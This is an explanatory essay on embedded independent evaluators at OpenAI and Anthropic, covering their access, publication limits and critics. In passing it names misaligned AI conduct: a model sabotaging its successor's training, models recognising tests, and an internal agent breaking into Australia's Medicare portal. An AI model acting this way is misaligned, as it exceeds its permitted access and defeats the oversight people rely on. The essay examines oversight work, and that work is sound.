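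Narayanan and Kapoor give two similar examples themselves. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to chat for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it. They note that neither product was used for anything highly consequential, which is a fair defence, since companies may well test a chatbot less carefully than a system that runs a power station.

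Narayanan and Kapoor's robot has to prove itself on errands before it is allowed to work in the warehouse, but AI companies don't always start a new model on minor work. They use it themselves, often long before anyone outside the company can try it, and its first job may be to help build the next model. A misaligned model might sabotage the training of its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

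### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something similar that month.

Such evaluators can do things that a customer trying out a model can't. They can study versions saved during training, including versions from before the model learned to recognise tests, and they can see what the training rewarded. Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for almost exactly the faults that ordinary tests miss. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains, the team will check four claims:

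- Training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests don't bring such behaviour out.
- Models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced this arrangement on 16 November, along with agreements with METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Many safety researchers thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed really free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Von Arx said conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that there are no standards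 yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The evaluators also face limits on what they may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

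Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a further restriction. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI and examine at least one model that the company uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models. That leaves a large gap in what the public can learn, since the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them.

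METR has better terms at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees have been working there since October, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help criminals or competitors.

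Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. Gyges says METR has too few staff, and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. Much of this is true, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

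It is harder for anyone else to check METR's reasoning. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but according to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

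Anthropic had the right to veto an earlier METR review entirely, but it removed nothing. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on a report Anthropic had written itself. A company has more to keep secret when evaluators see more.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads its British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy instead. This seems reasonable, since a confidential copy would let someone outside the company check the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.
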